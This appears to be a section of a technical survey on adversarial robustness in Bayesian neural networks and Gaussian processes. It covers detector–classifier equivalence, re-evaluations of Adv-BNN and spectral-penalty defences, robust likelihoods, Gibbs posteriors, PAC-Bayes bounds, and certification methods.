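Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though a slow one, that withstands changes half as large. This gives a way to check the claims made for the detectors of 2017 and 2018, which seemed plausible partly because spotting an attack sounds easier than resisting one. Suppose someone reports a CIFAR-10 detector that handles 90% of images correctly at ρ = 8/255, meaning that it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version. Tramèr points out that this implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ρ = 4/255. The best known classifier at the time reached about 79%.

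The construction adds computation but no training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classification more than a lack of computing power does. If extra computation alone were enough, someone could probably have used it to build a better classifier already.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that one can use a classifier robust within ρ/2 to build a detector robust within ρ. The detector searches all points within ρ/2 of an input and rejects the input if the classifier gives any of them a different label. This works because if an altered image x′ is at most ρ from an ordinary image x, the point halfway between them is within ρ/2 of both. The classifier is robust around x, so it labels the halfway point correctly. If it labels x′ incorrectly, the detector finds the disagreement and rejects x′.

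The same relation holds in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The relation also means that if every classifier for a task must trade accuracy for robustness, every detector must make a similar trade, including one based on a BNN's uncertainty.

An AUC measured against a few attacks is a much weaker claim than the one in Tramèr's theorem, which covers every perturbation within the budget. Feinman and colleagues' figures would imply a record-breaking classifier only if their detector performed as well against every attack, and Carlini and Wagner found that it does not. Detectors and classifiers match closely when the defences have a mathematical guarantee, because no stronger attack can overturn those figures. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 detector whose guaranteed error rate is within 3% of what his construction gives when applied to the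 best guaranteed classifier.

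## Bayesian networks altered to resist attack, and certificates for them

Ordinary Bayesian inference does not make networks robust, so several groups have tried to add robustness by changing the prior, the training data or the likelihood. Others have worked on certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a set limit can change a given prediction. A certificate doesn't depend on finding the best attack, so faulty attack code can't make the network look more robust than it is.

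### Smoother priors and spectral penalties

The simplest change is a prior that favours small weights, because a network with small weights has an output that changes slowly with its input. Blaas and Roberts proved that the Lipschitz constant of the averaged ReLU network is at most the product of the average norms of its weight matrices. Their networks had four such matrices, so cutting the prior variance tenfold, which shrinks each weight by a factor of √10, should make networks drawn from the prior about 100 times less steep. The estimated constants before training roughly match this: 13,417 at a variance of 10, 126 at 1, and 0.9 at 0.1. After training, the constants differed by less than a factor of ten, because a network needs some steepness to tell digits apart.

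Over this range, accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits stayed between 93% and 95%. At a variance of 0.01 it fell to 10%, because the network gave the same output for every image, which no attack could change. Its average loss was 2.3, or ln 10, the loss of a model that gives every digit a probability of 0.1. At a variance of 0.1 the loss under attack was 3.6, which is worse than that of the equal-probability model. None of the four variances gave a network that was both accurate and robust, although Feng and colleagues describe the experiment as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

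*Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead adds a training penalty based on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. Feng and colleagues re-tested the method on MNIST and found that the original attack followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, although pixels run from 0 to 1. Clipping moved every pixel to the limit of its allowed change at each step, so the attack could only try extreme changes.

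The network's accuracy under PGD was already low with the faulty attack, and it fell further when Feng and colleagues corrected the attack. It fell from 11.4% to 4.2% at ρ = 0.16, the budget at which Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, and from 3.6% to 0.04% at ρ = 0.3.

### Adversarial training of a Bayesian network

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined mean-field variational inference with adversarial training. They fitted the distribution q by maximising

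Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of E_q[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ, w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

This is the usual variational objective, except that an attacker first alters each training image to minimize the average log-probability of its label. In practice they also multiplied the KL term by a factor of at most 1, because the full penalty can be too strong for large networks.

A plain BNN gave no protection in these tests. Images made to fool an ordinary network lowered the BNN's accuracy about 85% as much as images made to fool the BNN itself. Adv-BNN seemed much better. On CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.035, it was 45.4% accurate under PGD, compared with 31.1% for an ordinary network with adversarial training. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 made little difference.

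Liu and colleagues drew new weights at every attack step and expected the noise in the gradients to cancel over many steps. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, objected that the gradient from a single draw can point in an unrepresentative direction. Taking more steps does not fix this, because every step is equally noisy. He instead averaged the gradients over many draws before each step, and tested the networks on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96-pixel photographs. He could not test the other two datasets because of problems in the published code.

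| STL-10 network | Unaltered | ρ = 0.035, one draw per step | ρ = 0.035, averaged | ρ = 0.07, one draw per step | ρ = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% | same |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Averaging the gradients removed Adv-BNN's advantage. The original gap also came partly from a weak baseline, since Zimmermann's better-tuned ordinary network beat the one Liu and colleagues had used. Training Adv-BNN on the stronger attack gave it a slight lead, but he thought this might only reflect the choice of settings. His attack still averages the gradients of separate losses, so an attack on the averaged prediction might lower the BNN's figures further.

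In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense* (2022), Bao Gia Doan and colleagues identified another problem. As Feng and colleagues summarise it, adversarial training of the Adv-BNN kind can make the posterior collapse onto a single peak, so the sampled networks resemble one another and averaging them adds little. Doan and colleagues proposed an "information gain" objective as a more principled form of adversarial training. Feng and colleagues find the observation about collapse interesting but do not report attacking Doan and colleagues' networks.

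### Training on guaranteed bounds

All these methods train against attacks that may not find the worst case. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, trained against a guaranteed bound on the worst case instead. They replaced the ordinary likelihood with a "robust likelihood":

λ · p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of p(y | x + δ, w)

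With λ = 0.25, three quarters of the weight falls on the worst case. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable, so they used a lower bound from interval bound propagation. This method follows a range of possible values through the network. If a layer's inputs have centres μ and can each vary by up to r, then its outputs, before the activation function, have

centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r

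Suppose pixel x₁ lies within 0.1 of 0.5, pixel x₂ lies within 0.1 of 0.2, and a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂. The output's range has centre 0.8 and radius 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it runs from 0.5 to 1.1. Applying the activation function to both ends gives the input range for the next layer, which repeats the calculation. At the last layer, combining the lowest score for the true class with the highest scores for the others gives a lower bound on the true class's probability.

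The bound is always valid but often loose, because the method treats the units in a layer as if they varied independently. If two units both output x₁ and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Wicker and colleagues certify a BNN's averaged prediction by averaging these bounds over the sampled networks. Suppose a two-class BNN has three sampled networks, with lower bounds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for the true class. The average is 0.6, so no attack within the budget can change the BNN's label, though the third network might misclassify the input. For a safe ball in Gal and Smith's sense, with ε = 0.1, the average would have to be above 0.9. The guarantee holds for a fixed set of sampled networks. If the model draws new ones for every prediction, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

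With the robust likelihood, the best networks had a certified accuracy of 75% on MNIST and 73% on Fashion-MNIST at ρ = 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 1/255. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets are smaller than the usual attack budgets of 0.3 and 8/255. The best results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through.

Networks with standard training had a certified accuracy of 0% on MNIST for every inference method. Networks trained on PGD examples also had a certified accuracy of 0%, although they were about 80% accurate under PGD attack. The bound may be too loose, so a certified accuracy of 0% does not prove that attacks succeed. The faults that Feng and colleagues found in this paper's attack code affect its PGD figures but not its certificates.

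Wicker and colleagues also report that training with the robust likelihood made most networks less certain about unfamiliar images. But the entropy they define is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. An increase in it shows that the individual networks became less certain on average, but does not show that they disagreed more.

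### Is the result still a posterior?

Feng and colleagues object that none of these training methods is standard Bayesian inference. Variational inference works because of an identity:

log p(D) = ( E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) ) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the part in brackets lowers the last term by the same amount, which brings q closer to the posterior. In adversarial training, the attacked images replace D and change whenever q changes. The left side is then no longer fixed, so a higher objective need not mean a better approximation to the original posterior. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about the robust likelihood, which keeps the images but changes the objective.

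Despite the objection, such a network can still meet the conditions of Gal and Smith's theorem. The proof uses only the averaged prediction and the disagreement between networks, so any distribution over weights with the right properties would do. But the network's uncertainty loses its usual meaning, because it no longer reflects what the training data leave uncertain under the original model. Any robustness the network gains may come from the adversarial training alone, as Feng and colleagues point out for Adv-BNN.

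Generalised Bayesian inference offers one reply. It defines a Gibbs posterior from any loss, not just from a likelihood:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) · exp(−total loss of w)

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. If it is each network's worst-case loss, the result is a well-defined "robust posterior" that variational inference can validly approximate.

This description fits the robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues better than their own does. They call it a well-defined probability, but it takes a separate minimum for each label, so its values may not add up to 1. If a network's probability for class 1 ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 within the budget, the minimum is 0.6 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 0, which add up to only 0.8. This is not a problem if the likelihood is treated as the exponential of a loss, which doesn't have to add up to 1. The description does not fit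 Adv-BNN, because its attacker chooses one altered image against the average of all the networks, so each network's loss depends on the others.

### A robust posterior with proved bounds

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* uses a Gibbs posterior for a model simple enough to solve the attacker's problem exactly. The model predicts y as w·x with noise variance σ². Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack moves x along w, in whichever direction increases the error. The worst-case loss for one example is then, apart from a constant,

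(|y − w·x| + ρ‖w‖)² / 2σ²

If the error is 1, ‖w‖ is 5 and ρ is 0.1, the attack raises the error to 1.5 and the squared error from 1 to 2.25. The robust posterior therefore favours smaller weights.

On all seven regression datasets, the robust posterior had a lower average loss under attack than the ordinary one. The reduction ranged from 0.002 to 0.036, and on some datasets it was smaller than the variation between runs. On unaltered data, the ordinary posterior did better on five of the seven.

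The paper also proves PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's average loss on new data using its performance on the training data. When the attacker's budget is the same in training and testing, the bound for the robust posterior includes the term s²/(2(1 − c)), where

c = 2σₚ²(σₓ² + ρ²)/σ²

s² = 2(cd − c + 1 + σₓ²‖w*‖²/σ²)

Here σₚ² is the prior variance, σₓ² measures the size of the inputs, d is the number of features and w* is the true weight vector. This term does not shrink as the training set grows. The paper's synthetic test has d = 5, σ² = 1/9, σₚ² = 0.01 and ‖w*‖² = 0.5. With σₓ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the term is about 7.6, while a perfect model has an average loss of 0.32 on unaltered data. The bound is therefore valid but very loose, and computing it requires knowing the size of the true weights.

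The paper calls these the first rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial robustness, but *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already reported non-trivial bounds for other models. Such bounds cover average performance, so they do not guarantee that any particular input has no adversarial examples within a given distance.

### An attacker inside the model

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* treats the attacker as one more source of randomness. A conditional distribution p(x′ | x, w), called a channel, describes how the attacker might alter an input x. For training, the likelihood of a label becomes its average over the possible attacks:

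∫ p(y | x′, w) p(x′ | x, w) dx′

These averages add up to 1 over the labels, unlike the separate minimums in the robust likelihood, so Bayes' rule gives a true posterior. The posterior belongs to a different model, which assumes that each label was produced from an attacked version of the image. The paper shows that adversarial training is the limit in which the attack is certain and a single setting of the weights replaces the posterior. It also proves that an earlier scheme, Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018), samples from conditional distributions that no joint distribution could have.

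A second defence leaves training unchanged. Given an input x′, it treats every training image as a possible original and weights the model's prediction for each by the probability that an attacker would have turned that image into x′. If the attack is modelled as Gaussian noise, this amounts to a soft nearest-neighbour vote. The defence needs the whole training set at prediction time.

The researchers tested small convolutional BNNs, trained by variational inference, on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 2.

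| Defence | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training on one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks made by a trained network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Weighted vote over training images | 89% | 83% | 81% |

Modelling the attack as random worked much better than the deterministic version in the second row. But the deterministic version trained only on one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues' standard method uses PGD, so the table does not show that the new defences beat the standard one. The mixture also included PGD, so the network had trained on the kind of attack used to test it.

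The framework did not remove confident errors. The mixture defence had an average negative log-likelihood of 2.88 under PGD. By the same calculation as for HMC, the model gave the true label a probability of about 0.00007 in a typical wrong answer. The paper also tests a version of PGD+, but its second stage appears to raise the model's uncertainty, whereas Feng and colleagues' version lowers it. This would explain why even the undefended network kept 53% accuracy against the paper's version.

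### Certifying the networks in a posterior

A certificate can also cover the sampled networks one by one. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define probabilistic safety as the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives an acceptable output at every point of a chosen region. For a digit, the region is the ball of radius ρ around the image, and an output is acceptable if it keeps the BNN's original label. Their method computes a lower bound on this probability for a Gaussian posterior with independent weights:

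1. Draw one setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Put an interval around each weight, which together form a box of similar networks.
3. Propagate the ball of inputs and the box of weights through the layers together. Each product of a weight and an input takes its smallest and largest values at the ends of their intervals.
4. If every possible output is acceptable, keep the box. Otherwise discard it.
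5. Repeat many times, and merge the boxes that overlap.
6. Add up the posterior probabilities of the remaining boxes.

The probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls within its interval, so it shrinks quickly as the network grows. An interval extending two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 95.4% of a weight's probability, but a box made of 100 such intervals contains only about 1%. For one box to contain 90% of the posterior of a network with a million weights, each interval has to extend about 5.3 standard deviations on either side. Every network in that box must pass the test, including those in which all the weights shift in the most harmful direction. This is feasible only if the posterior is very narrow. The certificate is therefore easiest to get for a BNN whose networks hardly differ, but Gal and Smith's second condition requires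 them to disagree away from the data.

On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues used a radius of ρ = 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and ρ = 0.001 for networks with two. For a network with two layers of 256 units, the certified probability was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. However, a ball of radius 0.001 around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image.

The method is more useful when there are few inputs. A BNN for avoiding mid-air collisions takes four measurements, such as the vertical distance between two aircraft, and advises the pilot whether to climb or descend. Wicker and colleagues certified that, with a probability of at least 0.97, a sampled network gives the same advice throughout each chosen region of inputs. This took about two minutes with intervals. A tighter method, which bounds each layer with straight lines, raised these lower bounds to between 0.98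 and 0.99 but took about five times as long.

Probabilistic safety alone does not guarantee that the averaged prediction is correct. Suppose 95% of the networks give the right class a probability just above 0.5 throughout the ball, and the rest give it zero. The average is about 0.48, so the label is wrong. If each of the 95% gives the right class at least 0.95, the average is at least 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, which is enough for a safe ball with ε = 0.1. One can certify this by requiring a high probability in step 4, not just the right label.

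*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to the averaged prediction and to convolutional networks, and adds upper bounds, which can prove that a model is not robust. *BNN-DP* (2023) bounds the averaged prediction layer by layer, and gave tighter intervals than an earlier method on a problem with one input. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses a criterion that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

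### Certifying a Gaussian process

One can bound a GP's predictions directly, without using boxes of weights. According to *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Arno Blaas and colleagues (2020) did this for classification by bounding the highest and lowest class probabilities an attacker can reach, and Andrea Patane and colleagues (2022) did a similar analysis for regression. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* reports a GP classifier that was accurate and provably robust.

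Such a bound can be computed for a GP with the squared-exponential kernel, whose mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training point. If a training point is a distance r from x, an attacker with budget ρ can change that distance only to somewhere between r − ρ and r + ρ. This limits each kernel value, and adding up the worst case for each term gives a lower bound on the mean. In the earlier example with the value 3 at position 0, −3 at position 1 and a lengthscale of 1, the bound at position 0 stays positive until ρ = 0.5, exactly where the mean changes sign, so the certificate is as good as possible. With many training points it would be looser, because no single perturbation can produce every worst case at once.

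A similar calculation covers inputs far from the data, which none of the BNN certificates above attempts. Let A be the sum of the sizes of all the terms in the mean when each kernel value is at its maximum. At a distance r from the nearest training point, the mean is at most A·exp(−r²/2ℓ²) in size. With a probit link and ε = 0.1, the prediction cannot be confident once this is below 1.28, which happens when

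r > ℓ · √(2 ln(A/1.28))

For A = 3, the value in the example with one observation, this distance is 1.3ℓ, compared with a true value of 0.61ℓ. For A = 1,000, it is only 3.65ℓ. One can therefore prove that such a GP has safe balls around its training points and gives no confident answers far from them. Between those distances, the GP may still be confidently wrong if ℓ is too long for the data.
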